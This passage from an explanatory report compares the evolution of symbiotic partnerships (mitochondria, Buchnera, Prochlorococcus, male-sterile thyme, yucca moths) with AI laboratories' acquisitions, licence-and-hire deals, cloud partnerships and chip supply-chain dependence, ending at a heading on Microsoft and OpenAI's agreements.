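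These results assume that whatever benefits one partner harms the other, which makes conflict more likely than between partners that trade waste products. The model also starts after the partners have become inseparable, whereas Krishnan and colleagues' model ends with the symbiont still on the host's surface. Krishnan and colleagues write that research on the origin of eukaryotes still severely lacks suitable models, and the stage between those covered by the two models, when the bacterium entered the host and the partners lost the ability to live apart, remains the least understood.

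## Does one partner end up controlling the other?

Queller calls the merger that produced the mitochondrion egalitarian because both partners continue to reproduce. That leaves open which partner is in control. In a human cell, the nucleus holds the genes for nearly every protein in the mitochondrion, including the proteins that copy mitochondrial DNA. Several AI laboratories have ended up in a position similar to the mitochondrion's inside large technology companies, while a few others have taken a large company's money and become more independent.

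### How the host took over the mitochondrion

Human mitochondria have 37 genes, 13 of which code for proteins. *Caulobacter crescentus*, a free-living bacterium from the same broad group as the mitochondrion's ancestor, has about 3,800 genes. A human mitochondrion contains more than 1,000 kinds of protein, so the cell must make nearly all of them from genes in its nucleus and send them in.

Some of the missing genes disappeared because the host already supplied what they made. Others moved to the nucleus. When a mitochondrion breaks open, fragments of its DNA can enter the nucleus and become part of a chromosome. If a fragment carries a working gene, the cell may then make the protein it encodes in the main compartment, where the mitochondrion cannot use it. But if the transferred gene acquires a short sequence that works as an address label, channels in the mitochondrion's membranes pull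 the protein in. The mitochondrion's own copy is then redundant, so a mutation that destroys it does no harm.

Genes move mostly from mitochondria to the nucleus because a cell has many mitochondria but only one nucleus. The cell can survive when a mitochondrion breaks open and releases its DNA, but it dies if its nucleus breaks open. Transfers also become easier over time, since one set of channels can import many proteins. Eventually the organelle cannot build or copy itself without the host.

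### Losing genes by chance

A symbiont can also lose its independence without passing genes to the host. The bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola* lives inside aphids and makes essential amino acids that are missing from the plant sap they eat. Aphid mothers pass the bacterium to their offspring. In the pea aphid, *Buchnera* has about 600 genes, compared with about 4,300 in its free-living relative *E. coli*. *Comparative genomics of the primary endosymbiont Buchnera aphidicola in aphid hosts* reports 684 different genes across 72 *Buchnera* lineages, with only 256 present in all of them. Most of the lost genes seem to have disappeared rather than moved into the aphid's genome.

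*Buchnera* has even lost the genes for making phospholipids, the main material of cell membranes. According to *Featured Organism* (2001), it must either use the aphid's phospholipids or make its own with aphid enzymes. It has also lost some of its DNA repair machinery, which probably speeds up further gene loss.

Natural selection reliably removes slightly harmful mutations only in large populations. Each aphid inherits a small sample of its mother's *Buchnera*, and chance affects which bacteria are passed on. *Metabolic Networks of Sodalis glossinidius* lists such bottlenecks, repeated every generation, as a cause of gene loss in insect symbionts.

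Slightly harmful mutations accumulate much faster in small populations, according to a standard formula that Lynch and colleagues use. In a population of 100 bacteria, mutations that lower reproduction by 0.1 per cent accumulate at 90 per cent of the rate of mutations with no effect. That figure falls to 31 per cent in a population of 1,000 and to almost zero in a population of 10,000.

Exchanging genes would help, because it can combine the undamaged parts of two genomes, but *Buchnera* lineages in separate aphids have almost no opportunity to do this. If the least damaged lineage dies out by chance, the others cannot easily recreate it, so the damage tends only to increase. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* describes it as one of the most widely accepted explanations for gene loss in bacteria that live inside hosts. Mutations in bacteria delete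 DNA more often than they add it, so damaged genes eventually disappear.

*Testing the Domino Theory of Gene Loss in Buchnera aphidicola* points to clear evidence that selection, as well as chance, affects which genes the bacteria lose. An aphid whose bacteria stop making amino acids leaves fewer offspring, so selection among aphids can preserve the genes for making amino acids while the bacteria lose the genes for their own membranes.

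Strict inheritance reduces conflict between the partners, but it also confines the symbiont to small, isolated populations, where its genome decays until it can no longer live alone.

### Captivity or partnership?

In 2017, the biologists Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon argued in *Endosymbiosis: The feeling is not mutual* that endosymbiosis is closer to captivity than partnership, because the host exploits the symbiont. *Metabolic Contributions of an Alphaproteobacterial Endosymbiont in the Apicomplexan Cardiosporidium cionae* likewise calls endosymbiosis "rooted in conflict" and says the invading bacteria rarely benefit in the long term.

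In the clearest example of captivity, the single-celled *Paramecium* captures *Chlorella* algae from the water and limits their numbers. The algae multiply faster when they live freely, according to *Bodo saltans (Kinetoplastida) is dependent on a novel Paracaedibacter-like endosymbiont*. Hosts can also replace their captives. Some aphids have lost *Buchnera* and carry a yeast-like fungus instead.

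A symbiont can lose its independence and still succeed in evolutionary terms, because that success is measured in descendants. A symbiont that passes only from a host to the host's offspring has more descendants whenever the host does, however few genes the symbiont has left. West and colleagues apply this reasoning to both *Buchnera* and mitochondria. Mitochondria are extremely successful by this measure, since almost every animal, plant and fungus carries them. Even the mitochondrial genes that moved to the nucleus still reproduce with the host.

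The two views rest on different comparisons. Keeling and McCutcheon compare the symbiont with what it might have been outside a host, and *Buchnera* has certainly lost abilities that *E. coli* still has. The reply compares the symbiont's present options, and a bacterium that cannot make its own membranes can gain only through its host. This explains why *Buchnera* helps aphids, but it doesn't show that its ancestors gained by moving in. However, *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* suggests that algae trapped inside a host could benefit if they would otherwise have died in a harsh environment.

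Control is lopsided regardless of who benefits. In Lynch and colleagues' model, selection among hosts can make symbionts evolve to help their hosts, but nothing can make hosts evolve to help symbionts, because all the symbionts competing inside a host share that host. Even so, symbionts in the model often evolve to exploit their hosts.

### Buying the laboratory, or only its people

None of the reports on takeovers of AI laboratories compares them with endosymbiosis, so the comparison is only an analogy. A laboratory's know-how is in its staff, methods and models, and these can move to a larger company much as an endosymbiont's genes moved to its host's nucleus.

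Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported price of more than $500 million. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure and that Google had ended the talks. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis became head of the combined laboratory, which builds Google's Gemini models. Google kept ownership, but some day-to-day control of its AI research went to the leadership of the company it had bought.

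From 2024, large companies increasingly hired a laboratory's leaders and licensed its technology without buying the laboratory. The table gives the reported terms. Scale AI, which prepares training data, is a partial exception because Meta also bought nearly half of it.

| Deal | Reported price | Who moved | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection and Microsoft, March 2024 | About $650 million | Chief executive Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff | A smaller company selling AI to businesses |
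| Adept and Amazon, June 2024 | About $330 million | Chief executive David Luan and part of the team | A small company building AI agents |
| Character.AI and Google, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, with some researchers | The chatbot service and most of the staff |
| Scale AI and Meta, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49 per cent | Chief executive Alexandr Wang and some staff | A data company that soon lost business from Meta's rivals |
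| Windsurf and Google, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive Varun Mohan and some researchers | A coding product and most of the staff, which the start-up Cognition bought days later |
| Poolside and Nvidia, August 2026 | $6 billion, plus $1 billion invested | 109 employees received job offers | A company still run by its three founders |

Several of the people who moved gained considerable influence. Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, Luan took charge of one of Amazon's AI units, and Shazeer became one of three leaders of Gemini. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the FTC, the US competition regulator, describes these moves as part of a wider shift of AI talent into the largest companies.

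The remaining laboratory is often worth much less. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*, gives the example of Groq, a chip start-up that made a similar deal with Nvidia in December 2025. Nvidia paid $20 billion for a licence and Groq's top engineers, and by August 2026 investors valued the remaining company at $3.5 billion. Nvidia valued what remained of Poolside at $12 billion before its investment, but that figure is weaker evidence because the buyer helped to set it.

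The captivity view fits these leftover companies better than it fits the mitochondrion. A cell still needs its mitochondria after taking over most of their genes, and they reproduce whenever it does. But Microsoft could prosper whether or not the rest of Inflection survived. The investors' position also depends on how the buyer pays. Poolside plans to distribute the $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027, and they will keep it whether or not Nvidia makes good use of the technology.

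Poolside had little room to bargain. Its founders told shareholders that it had failed to raise the $2 billion it needed for a large cluster of chips within six weeks and had lost the cluster, according to iNews24's *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수* (2026). The company's letter to investors still insisted that the deal was "not an acquisition".

The legal label matters because American law requires companies to notify regulators before certain large mergers and acquisitions. Some lawmakers argue that licences like Nvidia's bypass merger review, according to 杨 in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工*. In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection, which involved a licence and job offers, counted as a merger, but cleared it because it found no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition.

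In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* described another such deal, which would give Google the start-up's technology and staff.

### SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Dawn's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* reported that xAI's investors would receive 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each of their own, although some executives could take cash. At those valuations, xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company. They still gain when SpaceX does, so payment in shares is closer to shared reproduction than a cash licence is.

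But Elon Musk already controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so the takeover didn't unite independent rivals. In the terms used earlier, common ownership had already made the two companies relatives. Musk had also combined two of his companies in March 2025, when xAI bought X, his social media platform, for $33 billion (Fortune, 2026).

Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding assistant, was unrelated to SpaceX when the two companies began training a coding model together on xAI's computers. IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) reports that SpaceX secured an option to buy Cursor in April 2026 and exercised it in June, two trading days after SpaceX listed on the stock market. The price was $60 billion in shares. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reports that the deal took effect on 14 August, after regulators approved it.

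Cursor already had annual revenue of nearly $2.6 billion, so it was not failing. It said it joined for computing power, and it told customers it would now have "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" (GPUs are the chips most developers use to train AI).

Cursor also lost an outside supplier by joining SpaceX. Two weeks after the deal closed, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop providing its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the end date. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had violated contracts before.

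Google and OpenAI similarly reduced their work with Scale AI in 2025 after Meta bought its stake in the company. A takeover can therefore make a company more dependent on the buyer than the contract requires, because the buyer's rivals withdraw. This only loosely resembles Muller's ratchet, since the rivals choose to withdraw and could reverse that decision.

### Laboratories that became more independent

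By January 2025, Microsoft had put a reported $13.75 billion into OpenAI. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google had invested $2.55 billion. FTC staff studied these three partnerships using internal documents, and many of the terms looked like the beginning of a takeover.

- The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. Anthropic committed at least $4 billion to Amazon and at least $3 billion to Google.
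- At least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud.
- At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.
- Engineers from at least one partnership worked inside the other company. One company called such employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring technical knowledge.

Some of the companies also recognised that the cloud company might eventually buy its partner outright, although others were less receptive to this. Not every term applied to every partnership, and the public version of the report leaves out many details to protect confidential information.

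The FTC's staff warned that a partnership could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers and could give its investor valuable information for competing products, but they did not judge whether the partnerships were illegal or harmed competition. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said such arrangements could create "lock-in" and deprive start-ups of inputs they needed. Two commissioners dissented in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

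Neither developer has lost its independence so far, and both sell directly to large numbers of customers. OpenAI has also renegotiated the contract that once made Microsoft its only cloud provider.

One possible reason is that their investors had limited voting power. Amazon and Google, for example, hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. But control of the votes would not have protected Character.AI, because Google needed only a licence and the agreement of the people it wanted to hire. Even a leading laboratory can lose its staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. They stayed after the board reinstated Altman, but if they had left, Microsoft would have acquired most of OpenAI's know-how without buying another share.

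Revenue is a better explanation, but an incomplete one. Inflection and Adept had little income compared with the cost of training large models, while OpenAI and Anthropic could use their sales to attract more investment. Cursor had far more revenue than most start-ups but still sold itself because it needed more computing power and relied on other developers for some of its models.

The laboratories differed most clearly in whether they could get money and computing power from more than one large company. Anthropic had two investors that competed in cloud computing, so neither could easily dictate terms by threatening to withdraw. Poolside lost its chip cluster and did not find a comparable alternative in time.

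This pattern comes from only a few cases, and cause and effect are hard to separate. Successful laboratories attract several suppliers, so Anthropic may have had alternatives because it was already doing well. OpenAI also grew quickly while it relied on Microsoft alone, so relying on a single supplier does not always lead to a takeover.

A symbiont that can reach other hosts, like a laboratory with several suppliers, is harder to control but has less to lose from harming its current host. A strictly dependent symbiont, such as *Buchnera*, is easier to control and has more to lose. Rival AI developers therefore face an awkward choice, because the alternatives that protect a company from a stronger partner also allow it to abandon an agreement. None of these takeovers joined two independent frontier developers, so they give no example of rivals accepting such dependence on equal terms.

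## Does the AI supply chain make developers depend on one another?

Companies can come to depend on one another without a takeover if each stops doing what another does better. Every AI developer relies on other companies for its chips, the machines that print them and often its data centres, and some of those companies earn much of their revenue from AI. In biology, mutual dependence usually seems to follow from an extreme division of labour, so the supply chain is a natural place to look for it among rival developers.

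### When specialising pays

The usual explanation for division of labour is accelerating returns, meaning that doubling the effort on a task more than doubles the result. Cooper, Frost and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, give two reasons this can happen. A task may take a lot of effort to set up, and a part-time worker must put in all of that effort for a small output. Two tasks may also interfere with each other. In cyanobacteria, for example, the oxygen from photosynthesis destroys the enzymes that capture nitrogen, so a cell that tries to do both captures nitrogen poorly.

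In an invented example, two identical companies each have 4 units of effort and together need both chips and models. The table compares their combined output under two arrangements.

| Output from each task | Both companies split their effort equally | Each company does one task |
|---|---|---|
| Effort squared (accelerating returns) | 8 chips, 8 models | 16 chips, 16 models |
| Equal to effort (constant returns) | 4 chips, 4 models | 4 chips, 4 models |
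| Square root of effort (diminishing returns) | 2.8 chips, 2.8 models | 2 chips, 2 models |

Chip manufacturing resembles the first row, because a modern plant costs many billions of dollars before it produces a single chip.

Partners that already differ can gain from specialising without accelerating returns. Suppose one company is four times as productive as the other at making chips, and the other is four times as productive at making models. Even with diminishing returns, they would produce 8 units of each by specialising, but only 7.1 if each split its effort evenly between the two. Cooper and colleagues expect such differences to matter mostly between species.

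They also describe a third route, in which two members specialise at the same time and each makes the other's specialism more valuable. Division of labour can evolve this way with diminishing returns too, but the members need some way to settle who does what. When cells in the models took on roles at random, it evolved only if returns accelerated.

By analogy, a developer and a chipmaker already differ enough to trade. But two developers with similar skills would have to agree on what each would give up, and each would give a rival control over something it needs.

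### How organisms lose what others supply

Specialisation turns into dependence when an organism can no longer perform the tasks it has left to others. *The Black Queen Hypothesis* (Morris, Lenski and Zinser, 2012) explains how natural selection can favour that loss. The name refers to the queen of spades, which players of Hearts usually try to avoid. Some biological functions use up resources but are "leaky", so neighbours benefit from them without contributing. A cell that loses the gene for such a function saves those resources and still benefits when its neighbours perform it. The loss spreads until the cells that still perform the function provide only just enough.

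Morris and colleagues' main example is *Prochlorococcus*, the most abundant photosynthetic organism in the ocean. Sunlight produces hydrogen peroxide in seawater, and in sterile water enough can build up within hours to kill a pure culture. Yet *Prochlorococcus* has lost the gene for the main enzyme that destroys peroxide. Other microbes destroy peroxide to protect themselves, and because it passes easily through cell membranes, they also remove it from the surrounding water. Without the enzyme, *Prochlorococcus* needs about 0.2 per cent less iron. Morris and colleagues calculate that where iron limits growth, a mutant with this advantage could make up 99 per cent of the world's *Prochlorococcus* in under 125 years.

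The loss benefits a cell only if the saving exceeds the harm from any shortfall in supply. For a cell that cannot survive alone, the paper's simplest formula sets that harm equal to the missing fraction of what the cell needs for full growth. A saving of 0.2 per cent is therefore worthwhile only if the neighbours supply more than 99.8 per cent of the protection required.

In *Experimental Evolution of Metabolic Dependency in Bacteria*, D'Souza and Kost (2016) grew eight populations of *E. coli* with a supply of all 20 amino acids, which the bacteria could initially make for themselves. After 2,000 generations, six of the eight populations contained mutants that depended on the supply because they could no longer make some amino acids. The average mutant had lost the ability to make ten. The mutants outcompeted their ancestor when the researchers supplied amino acids, but did worse than it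 without them. They made up only 0.6 to 7.5 per cent of the populations in which they occurred, and in one population they reached 5.7 per cent and then fell below detectable levels.

Bacteria that cannot make an amino acid grow much more slowly when their only source is what neighboring cells leak. Ramesh, Fara and colleagues (2026), in *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities*, placed *E. coli* that could not make one amino acid among normal cells and filmed them dividing. With plenty of the missing amino acid, the dependent cells doubled in 46 minutes, slightly faster than the normal cells' 50. When they relied on leaks, they took about three hours, compared with one hour for normal cells. They also grew more slowly near other dependent cells, which used up the same small supply.

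These results suggest that dependence evolves readily only where supply is plentiful. A company can save far more than 0.2 per cent by not building its own chip factory, so it can tolerate a much less reliable supplier. It can also foresee a shortage and rebuild a lost ability in time.

### From lithography machines to models

Chipmaking begins with lithography, in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips. Nikon and Canon make older types. ASML and its partners took decades to develop the technology, so a buyer cut off by ASML would have no other supplier for years.

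Most chip designers pay another company, called a foundry, to manufacture their chips. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that Taiwan's TSMC had 72.5 per cent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung was second with 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 per cent, according to *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026). These shares cover every kind of chip, so they probably understate TSMC's lead in AI chips. Demand from AI servers kept TSMC's advanced production lines full. A designer can move to Samsung, but usually has to rework the chip for Samsung's manufacturing process.

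AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. A buyer can normally switch among the three after months of testing. But 蘇 mentions a general memory shortage in 2026, and switching helps little if the other suppliers have already sold their output.

Nvidia is the largest seller of AI chips. Google, Amazon and AMD design alternatives, and Broadcom helps other companies design theirs. Switching from one company's chips to another's requires new software. Anthropic can run its models on chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, but Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the system for distributing the work took "years of significant investment" to build.

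Data centres are the next link in the chain. A developer can rent spare capacity within months, while building a new site may take years. The last link, the model developer, is the easiest for customers to replace. Many business customers already use models from several companies and can move work between them in days or weeks.

The largest contracts show how far ahead developers commit themselves. The table covers Anthropic, which had to disclose its terms before listing on the stock market. The minimums for the three large cloud companies come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the other terms come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

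| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | To April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity never delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
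| Google and others, for more of Google's chips | An estimated $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Payment depends on delivery and other conditions |

Anthropic owes the first three minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. Together they equal about four years of its revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate. Its total commitments came to about $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic, Amended*, by the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), though about $213.8 billion of that was conditional or cancellable. OpenAI signed contracts on a similar scale in late 2025, including $250 billion with Microsoft and a reported $300 billion with Oracle.

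### Why sharing a supplier does not join rivals

Later stages of the chain depend heavily on earlier ones. If TSMC stopped production, every leading developer would soon run short of new chips. But this dependence is mostly one-sided. TSMC needs customers, but while its advanced production lines are full, it can replace any one customer with another.

Developers at the same stage of the supply chain depend little on one another because they are substitutes. If OpenAI closed tomorrow, Anthropic could win many of its customers and perhaps take over its data centre contracts. Anthropic's prospectus describes the market for computing power as "intensely competitive". Both developers need computing power, but neither needs the other, and each could get more of it if the other were gone. The dependent bacteria in Ramesh and colleagues' experiment likewise slowed their neighbours by drawing on the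 same supply.

Rivals help one another indirectly by sharing their suppliers' fixed costs. Suppose five developers each pay a fifth of the $20 billion cost of a chip plant. If one disappears, the other four must pay $5 billion each instead of $4 billion. They would gain overall if each earned more than $1 billion from the lost rival's customers. With so few buyers at the frontier, the loss of one could also make suppliers slower to invest. Each developer therefore has a reason to want a large industry, but not to want any particular rival to survive.

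### Suppliers that are also rivals

The stages of the supply chain are not separate when one company works at several of them. Google designs chips, runs data centres and trains the Gemini models, which compete with the Claude models it hosts for Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft also develop their own models. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn enough about its business to compete better. All three suppliers also own shares in Anthropic and buy its models.

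Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX, which owns xAI, is the clearest case of two developers needing each other. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic supplied 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That was about $5.0 billion. Anthropic said it received $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts that quarter, but did not name the supplier. If these are the same $5.0 billion, about half of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure that quarter went to a rival.

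The commitment has also grown. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms SpaceX published in June with those Anthropic published in October. The monthly payment rose from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion at full delivery, and the earliest date for giving notice moved from August 2026 to January 2027. Musk had written in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's", so SpaceX had also wanted the freedom to leave.

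Either company can still end the arrangement within months. When the rent was lower, PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, or roughly two to four months' payments. Moving would probably cost more now, but Anthropic has said it plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity. If the arrangement ended, SpaceX would still have Google as a customer.

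The arrangement also ties Anthropic's success to only one part of SpaceX's business. SpaceX earns more rent when Anthropic expands, but xAI's models compete with Claude for customers. xAI cannot use the computers that SpaceX rents to Anthropic, so SpaceX has to weigh the rent against what its own models could earn with them.

A similar relationship may exist in the ocean. *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* (2025) found that plankton that compete with *Prochlorococcus*, along with other bacteria, help remove the peroxide that would otherwise kill it. Unlike SpaceX, these competitors receive no payment for the service and cannot withdraw it without endangering themselves.

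### Does specialisation prepare integration?

In several ways, AI developers are moving in the opposite direction from the path that most major transitions seem to have taken. If the industry were following that path, developers would be giving up functions and attaching themselves to particular suppliers.

**They design their own chips.** In June 2026, OpenAI and Broadcom presented Jalapeño, a chip for running trained models. OpenAI says the chip went from design to production in nine months, with help from OpenAI's own models. The company plans to install it at gigawatt scale over several generations. This shows that a developer with enough money and a skilled partner can acquire a missing function quickly. *Prochlorococcus* could regain its lost enzyme only by mutation or by picking up the gene from another microbe.

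But Jalapeño moves OpenAI's dependence further down the supply chain instead of ending it. *OpenAI 首款 AI 推理晶片「Jalapeño」亮相，攜手博通設計、台積電生產* (TechNews, 2026) reports that TSMC manufactures the chip. OpenAI therefore needs Nvidia less and Broadcom more, but still relies on the same foundry that Nvidia uses. *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a chip partnership with Samsung in September. Samsung has its own foundry, so the partnership might eventually give OpenAI an alternative to TSMC.

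Developers buy from several suppliers. Besides its three long-term cloud contracts, Anthropic has agreements with smaller providers such as Nscale and Lambda, according to 杨 in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*. Anthropic has also begun leasing chips in dedicated data centres, a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. Rent under the five-year leases totals $125.2 billion before interest.

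Anthropic pays extra for this flexibility. It told investors that its short-term computing power "currently costs significantly more" than comparable long-term supply. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic's computing costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the quarter when it bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing power. The extra cost gives Anthropic a reason to accept longer commitments, so independence is not always the better choice.

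**Suppliers enter their customers' business.** Google and Amazon sell computing power to model developers and also build their own models. This vertical integration puts several stages of production under one owner rather than merging rival developers, and it can strengthen a supplier that competes with its own customers.

Despite these exceptions, AI developers do depend on other companies, especially at the bottom of the chain, where no developer has built its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine. But even lasting dependence need not lead to integration. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* points out that Black Queen dependence requires no cooperators, only "passive helpers" whose activity happens to benefit others and who need not gain anything in return. Mitochondria and their hosts became one organism because they reproduced together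 as well as depending on each other, whereas companies that trade with each other can still grow at each other's expense.

### Where suppliers could stop the flow

A supplier has leverage over the companies that depend on it, even if they never integrate. ASML and TSMC have the most leverage in this chain because their buyers have no alternative. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that, according to supply-chain sources, TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly by October 2026.

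The suppliers furthest from the developer are the hardest to replace, but losing them would take the longest to affect its work. If ASML stopped selling machines, chip plants could keep running the ones they had, as long as they could maintain them. If TSMC stopped deliveries, developers could still train models on their existing chips. Either step would restrict future growth more than current work. A cloud company could interrupt a developer's work immediately by cutting off access, although the contract might forbid this and the developer might find capacity elsewhere.

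Governments already use chokepoints in the AI supply chain when they restrict exports of chips and lithography machines. A supplier that sells to several developers could also hold them all to a common limit. But it would lose sales by doing so, and the developers' shared dependence on it doesn't by itself give it a reason to want a limit.

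## What conflict remains inside a settled partnership?

A plant and its mitochondria depend on each other more completely than any AI developer depends on a supplier, but their genes can still conflict over whether the plant makes pollen. Botanists have found the effects of this conflict in more than 140 species. Microsoft and OpenAI have a much younger and looser partnership. They have rewritten its terms repeatedly since 2019, mostly to give each other more freedom, while the money passing between them has grown.

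### Mitochondria that disable pollen

Most flowering plants produce both seeds and pollen. A nuclear gene can reach the next generation through either, but in most species mitochondria pass only through seeds, because the embryo gets them from the egg cell. The plant's pollen therefore does not help spread its mitochondrial genes.

A mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant from making working pollen therefore does the mitochondrion no harm. If the plant puts the resources it saves into even a few extra seeds, the mutation spreads. Botanists call the result cytoplasmic male sterility, because the gene responsible is in the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus.

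Suppose an ordinary plant makes 100 seeds and its pollen fathers another 100 on other plants. A plant with the mutation makes 110 seeds but no pollen. Every seed inherits its mother's mitochondria, but has only a one in two chance of inheriting any particular copy of a parent's nuclear gene.

| Copies passed on | Ordinary plant | Plant without pollen |
|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrial gene | 100 | 110 |
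| Nuclear gene | 50 through seeds + 50 through pollen = 100 | 55 |

The mutation benefits the mitochondrial gene but greatly harms the nuclear one, which would do equally well with or without it only if the plant made 200 seeds. The geneticist Dan Lewis worked out this difference in 1941. If the plant makes between 100 and 200 seeds, the mutation helps its mitochondrial genes and harms its nuclear genes.

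Selection therefore favours nuclear restorer genes, which bring back pollen production. Many of them code for proteins that attach to the RNA copied from the mitochondrial gene and stop the cell from making the harmful protein. Plants still pass on the sterility gene in their mitochondria, but it has no effect while the restorer is present.

### Thyme and maize

Common thyme (*Thymus vulgaris*) shows how far this conflict can go in the wild. In southern France, female plants, which lack working pollen, make up from 5 to 95 per cent of a population, and about 60 per cent on average. They often produce at least twice as many seeds as hermaphrodites, which make both seeds and pollen.

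Given these figures, restorer genes, which turn females back into hermaphrodites, should spread quickly. Suppose a population has six females that make 200 seeds each and four hermaphrodites that make 100 each. The hermaphrodites father all 1,600 seeds, or 400 each. Each hermaphrodite then passes on 250 copies of a nuclear gene, which is (100 + 400) / 2, while each female passes on 100.

Thyme still has many females because the species has several sterility genes, and a restorer that works against one may not work against another. Thyme also colonises ground cleared by fire or abandoned by farmers. The few seeds that found a new population may carry a sterility gene without its restorer, so the conflict can start again there even if it has ended in a nearby population. Females tend to be most common in young populations.

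A species can also have this conflict without any visible sign of it. In 2006, Lila Fishman and John Willis reported that crosses between two monkeyflower species produced some plants with sterile anthers, the parts that make pollen. These plants had the mitochondria of *Mimulus guttatus* but lacked its restorer, which masks the effect of the sterility gene in ordinary *M. guttatus* plants.

Maize breeders have used cytoplasmic male sterility to produce hybrid seed, which requires one variety to receive pollen only from another. They once ensured this by removing the pollen-bearing tassels by hand. Mitochondria of the "Texas" type made that unnecessary by disabling the pollen, and restorers from the other parent gave the farmers' plants working pollen. By 1970 about 85 per cent of American maize had Texas mitochondria. But the protein that disables pollen also makes the plant sensitive to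 a toxin from a fungus, and the restorers did not prevent this sensitivity. In 1970 an epidemic of the fungus destroyed about 15 per cent of the national crop.

Even in the worst thyme populations, the conflict between plant and mitochondrion is limited to how the plant divides its resources, because both need the plant to reproduce. A mitochondrial gene can gain from the loss of pollen, but it loses if its plant makes fewer seeds. It also needs some plants in the population to keep making pollen, because thyme sets no seed without it.

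### Moths that stopped pollinating

Yuccas and yucca moths have more potential for conflict, because each produces its own offspring. A female moth gathers pollen from one yucca flower with tentacles on her mouthparts and flies to another. She lays eggs in its ovary and then packs the pollen onto its stigma, the part of the flower that receives pollen. Her larvae eat some of the seeds and leave the rest.

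Yuccas generally have no pollinator other than yucca moths, and the moths' larvae have no food other than yuccas, so the two groups of species depend on each other. But an individual moth could gain by laying more eggs or by not pollinating.

In 1994, Olle Pellmyr and Chad Huth described how *Yucca filamentosa* limits overexploitation by the moth that pollinates it. The plant makes far more flowers than it can turn into fruit and drops most of them within days. It is more likely to drop a flower that contains many eggs or has received little pollen, and the moth's young die with the flower. A moth that lays too many eggs in a flower may therefore have fewer surviving offspring.

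At least two lineages of yucca moth have evolved a way round this defence. *Tegeticula intermedia* and *T. corruptrix* descend from pollinators, but their females have lost the tentacles and do not pollinate. They lay their eggs in young fruit, after the plant has finished dropping flowers, and their larvae eat seeds from flowers that other moths pollinated.

The partnership is probably about 40 million years old and still has cheats, so age alone does not protect it. The cheats cannot take over completely, because without the pollinators they would have no fruit to lay eggs in.

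### Five agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI

Comparing Microsoft and OpenAI with plants or moths is only an analogy, since no source makes the comparison. But the companies have announced their terms often enough to show which conflicts they settled and how.

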